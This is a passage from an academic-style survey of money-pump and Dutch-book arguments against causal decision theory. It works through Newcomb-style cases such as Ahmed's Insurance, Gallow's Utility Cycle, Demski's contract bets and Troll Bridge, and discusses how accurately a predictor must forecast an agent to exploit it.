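Kment agrees that Suzie should take Bet 2 and changes CDT to recommend it. On Kment's view, agents should hold fixed every fact they are certain their decision does not affect. For Suzie, one such fact is that, given the laws, she takes Bet 1 only if P is false and Bet 2 only if P is true. With that fact fixed, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1. Ordinary CDT breaks this rule by giving weight to the outcome in which she takes Bet 1 and wins.

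Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose a smaller repair, in which an agent ignores any outcome it is certain would require a violation of the laws. This gives the right answer for Suzie, but Kment finds a case where it fails. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Let P now be the proposition that the past and the laws determine that the agent keeps its arm down. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails.

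An agent certain of determinism knows that it has a 40% chance of winning if it raises its arm and a 60% chance if it does not. Yet either act could lead to a win or a loss without breaking any law, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes nothing. If p is the agent's credence in P, the causal value is then 0.6p + 0.4 for raising the arm and 0.6p for keeping it down. The agent therefore raises its arm, which is the worse bet.

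Kment's rule handles this case because it evaluates each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with everything the agent cannot affect. Under this rule, an agent certain that facts it cannot affect determine its choice should follow EDT, and one certain that they do not should follow CDT. An unsure agent should take a weighted average of the two theories' evaluations.

Many causal theorists will find this hard to accept, because it implies that a convinced determinist should take one box in Newcomb's problem. The recommendation can also change abruptly. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the agent is certain that the past makes one of the choices 99.99% probable without determining it, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If the agent becomes certain that the past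 determines its choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that this abrupt change is reasonable because the relevant credences, which are conditional on each act's being possible, change just as suddenly.

Kment does not claim to solve other problem cases, such as those of Spencer and Wells. Under his theory, whether the buyer accepts the Adversarial Offer depends on his view of determinism. If he is certain that the past determines his choice, he values each box at −$0.25 and declines. If he is certain that it does not, he follows ordinary CDT and buys one, and he would pay 20 cents on the Monday before to avoid the sale. The seller only needs a predictor who is right 75% of the time, which is possible even if determinism is false.

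## Two-stage bets on the predictor's accuracy

In the opt-out version of the Adversarial Offer, the buyer takes a sure loss because he pays in advance to avoid a sale. A bookmaker can also cause a sure loss by letting the agent act and then offering a bet on whether the predictor was right.

Like the buyer in the Adversarial Offer, a causal agent uses the evidence its act provides only after it has acted. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem initially thinks that the two predictions are equally likely and that the predictor is right 90% of the time. It compares its options using the even credences, but once it has taken both boxes, it is 90% confident that the predictor expected this. It therefore bets on the boxes' contents at different odds from those it used when choosing which to take. Talbott's bettor, who sold a bet for 50 cents and bought it back for 60, lost money because of a similar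 difference in odds.

Ahmed built several cases on this gap. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he asks whether causal beliefs play a special role in decisions. He says the argument that they do not consists largely of "schemes for extracting money from the people who think" they do.

### Ahmed's Insurance

Spencer adapts one of these cases and calls the result Ahmed's Insurance. A transparent box holds $10, and the agent may take an opaque box alone or both boxes. If the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, that box holds $50. If she expected it to take both, the opaque box holds a debt of $50, which the agent must repay. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must make one of two bets:

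- A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 if she was and loses $75 if she was not.
- A bet that the predictor was wrong wins $75 if she was and loses $25 if she was not.

The agent knows all this from the start. Its net result depends on both choices and on the prediction:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet she was right | +$75 | −$125 |
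| One box, then bet she was wrong | +$25 | +$25 |
| Both boxes, then bet she was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, then bet she was wrong | +$135 | −$65 |

In the two middle rows, the bet works as insurance. An agent who takes both boxes is $60 up or $40 down before the bet, depending on the prediction. If it bets that the predictor was right, it loses $75 in the first case and wins $25 in the second, so it finishes $15 down either way.

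The agent can work out its first choice by reasoning backward from the bet. If the predictor's reliability is r, betting that she was right is worth 25r − 75(1 − r) = 100r − 75 dollars, which is positive when r is above 75%. At 90% it is worth $15, and the opposite bet is worth −$15. These values are the same whichever boxes the agent took. A causal agent, like an evidential one, will therefore bet that she was right, and it knows this before it chooses boxes.

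Let p be its credence that the predictor expected one-boxing. Given the bet it expects to make, the causal values of its first options are:

- Both boxes: −$15, whatever p is
- One box: 75p − 125(1 − p) = 200p − 125 dollars

With even credences, taking one box is worth −$25. The agent therefore takes both boxes, bets that the predictor was right and loses $15 for certain. It could have guaranteed a $25 gain by taking one box and betting that the predictor was wrong.

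At the outset, the agent would have preferred to take both boxes and bet that the predictor was wrong. With even credences, that sequence is worth 0.5 × $135 − 0.5 × $65 = $35, more than any other row of the table. But once the agent has taken both boxes, it is 90% confident that the predictor expected this, so the same sequence is worth 0.1 × $135 − 0.9 × $65 = −$45. It then prefers the bet that fixes its loss at $15. Although Spencer rejects CDT, he considers both choices rational and sees the loss as a conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves.

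A causal agent avoids the sure loss if p is above 0.55, because taking one box is then worth more than −$15 and the agent takes one box. Either choice looks better to the agent as it becomes more confident of making it. An agent sure of taking both boxes puts p at 0.1 and values taking one box at −$105, while an agent sure of taking one box puts p at 0.9 and values it at $55. The sure loss therefore falls on agents who begin with a credence above 0.45 that the predictor expected two-boxing, which may well include an agent who knows that it usually takes both boxes in such problems.

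An evidential agent always takes one box here and bets that the predictor was right, because it expects 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125 = $55. It also passes up the guaranteed $25, but for a gamble that it values more highly, and one time in ten it loses $125. Spencer counts an agent as exploited only if it follows a sequence that it knows will yield a particular sum when another available sequence was sure to yield more.

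The weakness of Ahmed's Insurance as a money-making scheme is that the agent has to play. A causal agent with even credences would walk away with nothing at the start if it could, since its two options are worth −$15 and −$25. The buyer in the opt-out case was free to decline every offer but still ended up paying.

### The original Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's original case, Newcomb Insurance, can lead a causal agent to a smaller sure gain than was available, but not to a sure loss. Weirich (2015), in a review also titled *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives the payoffs. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. The bets are the same as in Spencer's version. An agent who takes both boxes and bets that the predictor was right gains $25 for certain, but it could have gained $75 for certain by taking one box and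 betting that the predictor was wrong.

Spencer's version lowers the contents of the opaque box by $50 under either prediction and adds $10 to the transparent box. The $50 reduction turns the smaller gain into a loss. Without the added $10, a causal agent with even credences would value one box and both boxes equally.

Ahmed uses Newcomb Insurance to attack a principle behind two-boxing. Under this principle, an option is irrational if you know that some identifiable alternative would have left you better off in your actual situation. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is therefore irrational, because a one-boxer knows that taking both boxes would have brought another $1,000. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the principle for single choices should also accept it for sequences of choices. The causal agent's sequence is then irrational too, because the agent knowingly takes $25 when another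 sequence would have brought $75.

Weirich replies that a causal theorist can accept the principle only for single choices. An agent directly controls the option in front of it but has only indirect control over a sequence. A sequence should therefore be evaluated by evaluating each choice in it, not by comparing it with other sequences. This reply makes CDT consistent, but it weakens the complaint against one-boxers. A causal theorist who tells them that they could have done better by $1,000 now has to add that knowing one could have done better is not always a sign of irrationality.

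### Psycho Insurance

Ahmed also devised a case with a sure loss in which the agent is free to do nothing. In Psycho Insurance, the agent may press a button. Pressing loses $1 if the predictor expected the agent to press, and wins $1 if she expected it not to. The case resembles Andy Egan's story in which only a psychopath would press a button that kills all psychopaths. After choosing, and before learning the prediction, the agent may bet that the prediction was right. The bet wins 50 cents if the prediction was right and loses $1.50 if it was wrong.

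Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, sets out the possible results:

| | Predictor expected pressing | Predictor expected not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press and don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, but bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press and don't bet | $0 | $0 |

The bet again breaks even at a reliability of 75%. With a 90% reliable predictor it is worth 0.9 × $0.50 − 0.1 × $1.50 = $0.30, so the agent expects to take it whether or not it presses the button. Let q be its credence that the predictor expected it to press. Then:

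- Pressing is worth −$0.50, whatever q is.
- Not pressing is worth 0.5(1 − q) − 1.5q = 0.5 − 2q dollars.

Pressing is better whenever q is above 0.5. At 0.6, for example, not pressing is worth −$0.70. A causal agent with that credence presses the button, takes the bet and is certain to lose 50 cents. It could have lost nothing by leaving the button alone and declining the bet. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book. Schwarz replies that in his preferred version of CDT, the agent's credence would not still be above 0.5 at the end of its deliberation.

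If q is below 0.5, the agent doesn't press the button and takes the bet, which earns it 30 cents on average. An evidential agent does the same whatever credence it starts with. Yet pressing the button and declining the bet would have paid 50 cents more under either prediction. So a causal agent, whatever its credence, follows a sequence that pays less than some other sequence in both columns of the table.

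The evidential agent's sequence is also worse in both columns, but this should trouble evidential theorists less. Ahmed holds that comparing options column by column is legitimate only if the agent's acts are not evidence about which column is actual. Causal theorists require only that the acts don't influence which column is actual, and they use this comparison to defend two-boxing. Weirich suggests that causal theorists refuse to extend the comparison to sequences, especially where an earlier choice is evidence about the facts that determine the payoffs. Evidential theorists can answer that a single choice in Newcomb's problem is also evidence of this kind, so causal theorists need to explain why such evidence matters only when there are two choices.

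### Utility Cycle

The insurance cases produce a sure loss only for causal agents who start with suitable credences. In Gallow's Utility Cycle, the starting credences make no difference. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. The predictor leaves nothing in the box she expects the agent to take, $100 in the next box (A follows C) and a bill for $100 in the remaining one.

| | Predictor expected A | Predictor expected B | Predictor expected C |
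|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | +$100 |
| Take B | +$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | +$100 | $0 |

The predictor is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible errors 10% of the time. If all three boxes are available and the agent thinks it is equally likely to take any of them, each box has a causal value of zero.

Now suppose that C is no longer available. Let a be the agent's credence that it will end up with A, so its credence that it will end up with B is 1 − a. Its credence that the predictor expected A is then 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.7a. Its credence that she expected B is 0.8 − 0.7a, and its credence that she wrongly expected C is 0.1. The causal values are:

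- Box A: −100(0.8 − 0.7a) + 100 × 0.1 = 70a − 70 dollars
- Box B: 100(0.1 + 0.7a) − 100 × 0.1 = 70a dollars

B is worth $70 more than A, whatever a is. If the agent is going to end up with A, B probably contains $100, and if it is going to end up with B, A probably contains a bill for $100. By the same reasoning, C is worth $70 more than B when only those two are available, and A is worth $70 more than C.

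Gallow exploits this by having the agent choose through an assistant. The agent names a box, say A. The assistant then offers to fetch B instead for $60 and rules out C. Keeping A is worth 70a − 70 dollars and switching is worth 70a − 60 dollars, so a causal agent pays. It would also have paid to switch from B to C or from C to A. Knowing about the offer in advance doesn't help, because the agent will want to switch whichever box it names.

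For the scheme to work, the predictor must forecast the box that the agent finally takes. If she forecast only the box the agent named first, then after the agent named A, box B would hold $100 with a probability of 80% and a bill for $100 with a probability of 10%. B would be worth $70 on average, so an agent who paid $60 for it would gain $10 on average. But because she forecasts the final box, an agent who switches to B has an 80% chance of finding nothing in it, a 10% chance of finding $100 and a 10% chance of finding the bill. B is then worth nothing on average, so an agent who pays $60 for it loses $60 on average.

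This is only an expected loss, since one time in ten the agent finds $100 and finishes $40 ahead. Schwarz points out that the agent would be sure to lose $60 if the predictor were infallible. Even with a fallible predictor, the agent is certain to do $60 worse than it could have done by naming B at the start and refusing to switch.

The agent's mistake, if it is one, is in its second choice, when it ignores what switching would reveal about the boxes. The first choice only narrows the options to a pair in which one box looks better. The mistake in the insurance cases comes at a different point, since the agent there makes full use of the evidence from its first choice when it makes its second.

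The resulting preferences are circular, like those of the job candidate who paid the dean for one contract after another. Gallow shows that they also allow a scheme in which the agent pays before choosing. Suppose the agent will be offered box A and, if it refuses, a choice between B and C. It knows it would choose C over B, so refusing A means getting C, and it takes A. For $60, it can have B offered first instead, followed by a choice between A and C if it refuses. It would choose A over C, so refusing B would mean getting A, and it would take B. It values getting B instead of A at $70, so it pays the $60 to change the order.

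This behavior seems to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In an old story that Gallow retells, a diner prefers steak to chicken, but switches to chicken on learning that there is also fish. In Utility Cycle, A is unacceptable if the only alternative is B. If A is acceptable when C is also available, adding C seems to have the same effect as adding fish to the menu. Gallow replies that C is relevant because it gives the agent a new reason to favor A over B, namely that A beats C and C beats B. Causal theorists who accept this reply can keep the principle, but Gallow acknowledges that they still lose the $60.

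Causal theorists usually explain a two-boxer's poor results by saying that the predictor gave the two-boxer less to choose from. Gallow thinks that explanation is unavailable here, because an agent who was indifferent between the boxes and refused to pay would do better with exactly the same boxes. Schwarz disagrees. Suppose the predictor expects two agents to name A, but expects the first to keep it and the second to switch to B. For the first, she leaves nothing in A and puts $100 in B. For the second, she puts the bill in A and nothing in B. The agent who will switch therefore starts with a worse box, and by the time of the offer it has good reason to get rid of that box.

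Schwarz's point makes switching easier to understand, but the disadvantage is smaller than in Newcomb's problem. The contents of the three boxes always add up to zero, so the predictor only rearranges the money and does not give causal agents less overall. Schwarz himself finds it odd that an agent would pay $60 to replace whatever it had just chosen from three equivalent options.

### The agent's view of its own act

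Ahmed argues that CDT wrongly gives agents a special perspective on their own present acts. An agent treats other people's acts and its own past acts as evidence about what a good predictor expected. It makes an exception for the act it is now choosing, but only until it has acted. In the insurance cases, the bookmaker profits by offering one choice while this exception applies and another as soon as it ends.

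In the last chapter of his book, Ahmed criticizes a stronger claim, which he finds in Frank Ramsey. Ramsey held that a deliberating agent must not treat the acts it is considering as evidence about the past. If Ramsey was right, taking one box would not be evidence that the predictor had filled it, and even an evidential agent should take both boxes.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain what may have led Ramsey to treat present acts differently from past and future ones. He measured credences by the bets an agent would accept. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to press a button, and someone offers it $5 if it does. The offer is formally a bet on what the agent will do, but in practice it is a $5 reward for pressing, so the agent's response reveals nothing about how likely it thought pressing was. Bets on what it will do next week, or on a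 past act it has forgotten, don't have this problem. Ramsey accordingly allowed that people can try to predict their own future acts by standing back from their future selves.

Liu and Price argue that much of the dispute over whether agents can have credences about their present acts is terminological, because some philosophers count an intention as a kind of belief and others do not. The insurance cases do not depend on this dispute. The agent bets on the prediction only after it has acted, when even Ramsey's method can measure its credence, and it loses the same amount whatever we call its earlier state of mind.

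Schwarz reports the best argument Ahmed finds for Ramsey's claim, which is that for someone who is deliberating, "What will I do?" amounts to "What should I do?" A gambling addict knows that she has often given in to temptation, which is evidence that she will give in again but gives her no reason to. So if the two questions are the same, this evidence can't bear on what she will do either. Ahmed answers that "I will" can express either a prediction or an intention, and that only the intention should be unaffected by such evidence. Schwarz, who defends CDT, also rejects Ramsey's claim. An agent who is unsure what it will do in Newcomb's problem can think that a prediction of one-boxing would make one-boxing likely without thinking that the prediction would be a reason to take one box.

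As Weirich notes, CDT does not depend on Ramsey's claim. A causal agent can accept that taking both boxes would be strong evidence of what the predictor expected. In Ahmed's Insurance it has to accept this, or it could not foresee which bet it will make. It denies only that this evidence is a reason for or against taking both boxes. Ahmed therefore needs a further premise to turn his criticism of Ramsey into an objection to CDT, namely that evidence good enough to bet on just after an act is also good enough to guide the act. A causal theorist can reject this premise because the agent needs different information for each choice. To choose a bet, it needs the best available estimate of what the predictor did, and its own act is part of the evidence. But when it chooses between the boxes, it needs to know what each act would bring about, and neither act would change what the predictor did.

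## Betting on the gap between causal and conditional expectations

The Adversarial Offer and Ahmed's insurance bets depend on specially designed payoffs, but Abram Demski's argument starts from any decision problem in which an act's causal expected utility differs from its expected utility conditional on being performed. Demski argues that if the agent thinks there is some chance it will perform that act, a bookmaker can add two side bets that lose the agent money whatever it does.

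Demski first worked out the idea for Death in Damascus. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the agent thinks it is equally likely to stay or to run, and that Death will find it either way. As it chooses, it can add a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if it survives. CDT gives it an even chance of survival, so the side bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and the agent takes it. Right after the agent acts, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if the agent survives. The agent now sees no chance of surviving, so it accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so the agent loses 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 overall.

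### The two offers

Demski's later, general version has one bet before the choice and the other at the moment of choice. Let C be an act's causal expected utility and E its expected utility conditional on being performed. Suppose E is higher than C.

- Just before the choice, the bookmaker sells the agent a contract for 2d. If the agent performs the act, the contract pays the act's actual payoff minus C, and if this is negative, the agent owes the difference. If the agent does anything else, the contract is void.
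- At the moment of choice, she offers to buy the contract back for d. The agent can sell or refuse alongside any of the original acts.

If C is higher than E, the contract pays C minus the actual payoff, and everything else works the same way.

When the agent considers buying the contract, it is not yet choosing among the original acts, so it treats its later choice like any other uncertain event. If it performs the act, its payoff will average E. The contract is therefore worth the probability of the act multiplied by (E − C), and the agent buys it if this value exceeds 2d.

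At the moment of choice, CDT gives the act an expected payoff of C, so the agent values a contract that pays the actual payoff minus C at zero. The contract is void if the agent chooses any other act, so it is worth nothing in that case too. Selling it for d therefore looks like a gain whichever act the agent favors. But the agent bought the contract for 2d, so selling it leaves a net loss of d.

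The bookmaker doesn't have to predict anything. She needs only C, E and the probability of the act, and the agent knows all three.

### An example from Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% reliable and the agent has a credence of 10% that it will take one box. Its credence that she predicted one-boxing is then 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, which gives these values:

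- Causal value of one-boxing: 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $108,000
- Conditional value of one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Value of the contract beforehand: 0.1 × ($990,000 − $108,000) = $88,200

If the agent takes one box, the contract pays $892,000 when the box is full and costs $108,000 when it is empty. At the moment of choice, the contract's causal value is 0.108 × $892,000 − 0.892 × $108,000 = $0.

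A contract this large could change what the agent does, because under CDT, taking both boxes is worth only $1,000 more than taking one. Suppose the bookmaker offers $40,000 for the contract, and the agent's credence that the predictor expected one-boxing rises from 0.108 to 0.15 while it deliberates. Keeping the contract and taking one box is then worth $42,000 plus the expected contents of the opaque box, while selling it and taking both boxes is worth $41,000 plus the same expected contents.

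Demski fixes this by multiplying the contract's payoffs by a small number, such as 0.001. The contract then pays $892 or costs $108, which can never outweigh the $1,000 in the transparent box. Before the choice, the contract is worth $88.20, so the bookmaker can sell it for $80 and buy it back for $40. A causal agent takes both boxes and loses $40 on the two trades. An evidential agent would also buy the contract, but when it chooses, it values the contract at $882 if it takes one box. It therefore takes one box and refuses to sell.

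### An agent that foresees the buyback

This scheme, like the surprise refund in the Adversarial Offer, fails if the agent knows about both offers in advance, because the agent would not pay $80 for something it expects to sell for $40.

The Death in Damascus version avoids this weakness because the bookmaker makes her second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first. The same change works here. At the moment of choice, she offers $40 to any agent that will sell her such a contract, even if the agent has not bought one and would have to pay her whatever the contract yields. The agent foresees that it will accept. If it has bought a contract, the two contracts cancel out and it loses $40 overall. If it has not, it will have $40 and a liability that it now values at $88.20, so it expects to lose $48.20 overall. It therefore buys the contract and loses $40 for certain, although refusing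 both offers would have cost nothing.

### Doubt about one's own act

The contract's value beforehand depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to take one box:

| Credence in taking one box | Causal value of one-boxing | Conditional value of one-boxing | Value of the scaled-down contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $990,000 | $245.00 |
| 10% | $108,000 | $990,000 | $88.20 |
| 1% | $19,800 | $990,000 | $9.70 |
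| 0.1% | $10,980 | $990,000 | $0.98 |

If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, the contract is worth nothing and the scheme fails. This is a serious limitation in Newcomb's problem, where an agent sure of following CDT is sure of taking both boxes. The agent in the example must therefore be unsure whether it will follow CDT.

Demski suggests several sources of such doubt. An agent might occasionally try each option to learn about it, or follow a rule against doing anything it can prove it will do. Realistic agents also rarely know for certain what they will decide beforehand. He admits that this is speculation about how widely the argument applies. He also grants that an agent with limited computing power might reasonably tolerate small losses, and so keep a wide gap between C and E for acts it is very unlikely to perform.

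An agent is more naturally unsure what he will do when CDT does not single out an act. In the Adversarial Offer, if a buyer thinks he is equally likely to buy either box, the gap between his causal and conditional expectations for box 1 is about 94 cents. Before he chooses, a contract on that gap is worth about 47 cents to him. A causal theorist could insist that the buyer must already know which box he will buy. But as in Death in Damascus, a causal agent cannot stay sure of either option.

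### Bets that change the act

The argument also assumes that buying the contract does not change how likely the agent is to perform the act. Alex Appel showed how this assumption can fail, using an agent that chooses between a left path worth 0 and a right path worth −10. A cosmic ray might strike the agent, lowering its payoff by 1,000 and making it go right. Going right has a causal value of −10 but a conditional value of about −1,010, because the agent almost never goes right unless a ray has struck it.

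To exploit this gap as in Death in Damascus, the bookmaker would have to get the agent to go right. She might offer a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being struck by a cosmic ray. But going right with the bet is worth −10 + 12 − 1 = 1, which is better than going left. The agent therefore goes right on purpose, so going right is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray.

Demski replies that the bookmaker should sell the bet before the choice and keep it tiny. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, a bet that pays 2 if the agent is struck and goes right is worth about 2 millionths of a unit. The bookmaker can sell it for 1 millionth and buy it back for a tenth of a millionth when the agent chooses to go left, so the agent loses 0.9 millionths of a unit.

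Keeping the bets small protects the argument only if the agent prefers one act to another by some margin. If two acts are tied, any bet can change which one the agent prefers. Demski also concedes that different laws of probability might apply to acts we can influence, though he does not know what they would be. Ordinary Dutch book arguments ignore this issue too. People bet on elections in which they vote, and nobody concludes that their credences about the result are therefore allowed to violate the probability axioms.

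### Agents that explore at random

Alex Mennen objects that the argument fails for one of the agents Demski had in mind, which must take every option with some small probability and chooses only which option gets the remaining probability. Suppose such an agent intends to take both boxes but has a 10% chance of taking one instead. It buys the contract because it might slip and take one box, the only case in which the contract has value. When it then chooses to take both boxes and sell, it gives up a contract that is void if it does take both.

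Mennen then lets the agent decide in advance what to do with the contract if it slips, and the agent should decide to keep it. The causal value of one-boxing describes what would happen if the agent chose one box, not what to expect if it tried to take both and failed. If the predictor foresees slips as reliably as choices, a slip is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, and the contract is worth $882. The agent loses $40 when it takes both boxes and gains $802 on average when it slips, for an overall average gain of 0.9 × (−$40) + 0.1 × $802 = $44.20. If the predictor cannot foresee slips, and the agent takes one box only by slipping, one-boxing is not evidence about the prediction. C then equals E, and there is no gap to bet on.

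Demski answers that CDT is a standard for judging choices, not a description of how an agent works. It is supposed to give good advice to every agent, including one that explores at random. This agent may escape the Dutch book, but CDT still ranks taking one box and selling the contract above taking one box and keeping it, and so recommends a Dutch book. He adds that causal theorists already use their theory to advise agents who don't follow it. They cite the smoking lesion problem against EDT, even though it is hard to explain how an agent that consistently followed either theory could be in that problem.

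This reply works if the agent might choose to take one box. It is less convincing if the agent would one-box only by accident, because a causal theorist can treat the accident as an event in the world and advise the agent to keep the contract when it occurs. Demski's argument is therefore strongest against an undecided agent.

### Learning between the offers

Some critics say that the agent has good reason to change its mind about the contract, because at the moment of choice it knows what it is doing. Demski replies that the agent has observed nothing new, since considering what would happen if it took one box is not the same as learning that it will. Even if the agent had learned something, it would sell the contract whatever it learned, so it should not have paid twice the sale price a moment before.

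Mennen describes a case in which new information blocks the scheme. Suppose the agent is unsure what it will do only because it expects to learn something relevant before it chooses. The contract uses the old causal value of one-boxing, $108,000. If the agent's credence that the predictor expected one-boxing has since risen to 0.3, the scaled-down contract has a causal value of 0.3 × $892 − 0.7 × $108 = $192, and the agent will not sell it for $40 if it takes one box. The bookmaker could instead write the contract in terms of whatever the causal value turns out to be. But by then the agent will know its act, so C and E will be equal for the act it performs, and it has no reason to buy the contract initially.

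### Why the two values should agree

Demski concludes that C and E should be equal for any act the agent thinks it might perform. He presents his argument as a more precise version of a simpler one in Christiano's *EDT vs CDT* (2018). Christiano argues that an agent choosing between two options expects to face the results that are likely given the option it picks. It never expects to face the results that CDT assigns to an option, so he sees no reason for them to guide its choice.

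Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* revisits a proof, from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper, that the gap closes once the agent has acted. In Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT, an agent weighs each state by its credence that the state would obtain if the agent performed the act. Once the agent has taken one box, the counterfactual "if I took one box, the box would be full" is true exactly when the box is full. So when the agent learns that it has taken one box, its credence in that counterfactual must equal its earlier credence that the box is full given that it takes one. Fusco extends the proof to Lewis's version of CDT, which replaces definite outcomes with chances.

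The lemma does not show that an agent should use these later credences when it chooses. Fusco notes that causal theorists can treat appealing to them as the evidential reasoning they already reject in Newcomb's problem. Demski's bets are meant to show that an agent has reason to use them, because it can lose money by ignoring them until it has acted.

Demski once doubted that the bets supply this reason. The argument relies on dynamic inconsistency, and in *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) he asks why one inconsistency should count against CDT when EDT has others. He suggests that the argument may instead support updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy and does not revise it after later observations. He has since dropped the particular approach proposed there, and he now answers the question. If payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, EDT never recommends a plan that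 it will later reject. Newcomb's original problem is of this kind, and CDT is inconsistent in it. EDT becomes inconsistent only when payoffs also depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

### Equal values without evidential decision theory

Requiring C and E to be equal is weaker than requiring an agent to calculate C from E, as EDT in effect does. Demski resists the stronger requirement because of *Troll Bridge*, a problem whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gains 10 by crossing a bridge safely and nothing by staying put. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, in which case the agent loses 10. One such reason is a safeguard in the agent's program that makes the agent cross if it ever becomes certain that it won't.

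An evidential agent that trusts its own proofs can reason as follows. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. Crossing then looks worse than staying, so the agent would cross only if the safeguard made it, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" can also prove the claim. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion and stays put. It would do so even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion.

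A causal agent can cross if its causal expectations don't have to follow such proofs. Even if the proof existed, the agent could still expect to gain 10 and cross for that reason, and the troll would not set off an explosion. The argument that crossing leads to an explosion then fails. The conditional value of crossing is also 10, so a bookmaker has no gap to exploit.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski therefore proposes that the two values should agree in real situations but may differ in hypothetical ones. He has not found a rule that guarantees this, and experience alone may not produce it. He considers a repeated Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor, where the opaque box can hold $10 and the transparent one holds $1. If the agent takes only the opaque box and receives $10, it can conclude that taking both would have paid $11. If it takes both and receives $1,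 it can conclude that taking only the opaque box would have paid nothing. It can hold these beliefs forever because it never observes the result of the act it did not perform.

Demski's requirement extends beyond CDT as usually understood to any theory that values an act by what would happen if the agent performed it, including theories that count a decision's logical consequences as well as its physical effects. One such theory is timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is good, but knows no more about the agent's coming choice than the agent does. The choice then gives the agent no new evidence about her prediction, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. A timeless agent that took one box because it regarded her prediction as a consequence of its own decision would have a gap between its causal and conditional expectations. Demski concludes,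 with regret, that a timeless agent in this case must either take both boxes or be open to his Dutch book.

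## How predictable the buyer must be

Oesterheld and Conitzer say that the seller in the Adversarial Offer only needs to predict the buyer slightly better than chance. This is their answer to a causal theorist who might object that nobody could predict a causal buyer well enough to exploit him. Demski's bookmaker doesn't have to predict anything.

### The minimum accuracy

Suppose the seller puts money only in the box she predicts the buyer will leave. If she picked that box at random, he would still buy the empty one half the time. Let her accuracy be 1/2 + e and the amount she puts in the box be M.

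The buyer knows that exactly one box holds M, so he must give at least one of them a 50% chance or better. That box has a causal value of at least M/2 − $1, which is positive if M is above $2.

The seller hands over M only when she is wrong, so her expected gain is:

$1 − (1/2 − e) × M

This is positive if M is below $2/(1 − 2e). Any amount between $2 and that limit exploits the buyer. If she is right 55% of the time, for example, e is 0.05 and the limit is about $2.22. With $2.10 in the box:

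- The buyer sees a causal gain of at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05.
- The seller expects to gain $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055.

She earns most by putting in barely more than $2.

| Seller's accuracy | Amounts that exploit the buyer | Seller's expected gain per sale, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | None |
| 51% | $2.00 to $2.04 | 2 cents |
| 55% | $2.00 to $2.22 | 10 cents |
| 60% | $2.00 to $2.50 | 20 cents |
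| 75% | $2.00 to $4.00 | 50 cents |
| 90% | $2.00 to $10.00 | 80 cents |

With 55% accuracy and $2.10 in the box, the seller's edge is so small that it would take about 1,400 independent sales to be 97.5% sure of finishing ahead. But a causal buyer who is even slightly predictable is still not completely safe.

### Evidence from rock-paper-scissors

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the buyer to a rock-paper-scissors player, who also does best by being unpredictable. They cite an online program that, as of October 2020, had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. That amounts to winning about 62% of the rounds that were not draws.

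Laboratory studies also find that people are somewhat predictable. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), 52 students each played 300 rounds for money against a program. The program contained several models, each predicting the next move from a different number of past moves, and it followed whichever model had done best recently. It beat more than 95% of the students. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), 31 pairs of people played 480 games each. For most players, a similar model predicted moves more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

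People can correct some of their habits. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, assigned each participant to one of eight programs, each designed to exploit a different kind of pattern. Participants could often beat a program that exploited a simple pattern, such as switching to the move that beats one's previous move. They reliably lost to programs that tracked more complex patterns, such as how a player's choice depended on their last two moves. Brockbank and Vul also cite evidence that people choose more randomly against an opponent than when simply asked to be random, and that professional athletes randomize their tennis serves and penalty kicks well.

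All these programs faced people who made many choices in a row. A seller who meets a buyer only once has to rely on what she knows about his past or about people like him. She also needs to know something he doesn't, because if they both know that most people buy box 1, he will expect the money to be in box 2 and buy that box.

A causal theorist could say that a buyer with predictable habits is not following CDT. But then following CDT would require being unpredictable, which is impossible for some agents, such as a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read.

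### Tossing a coin

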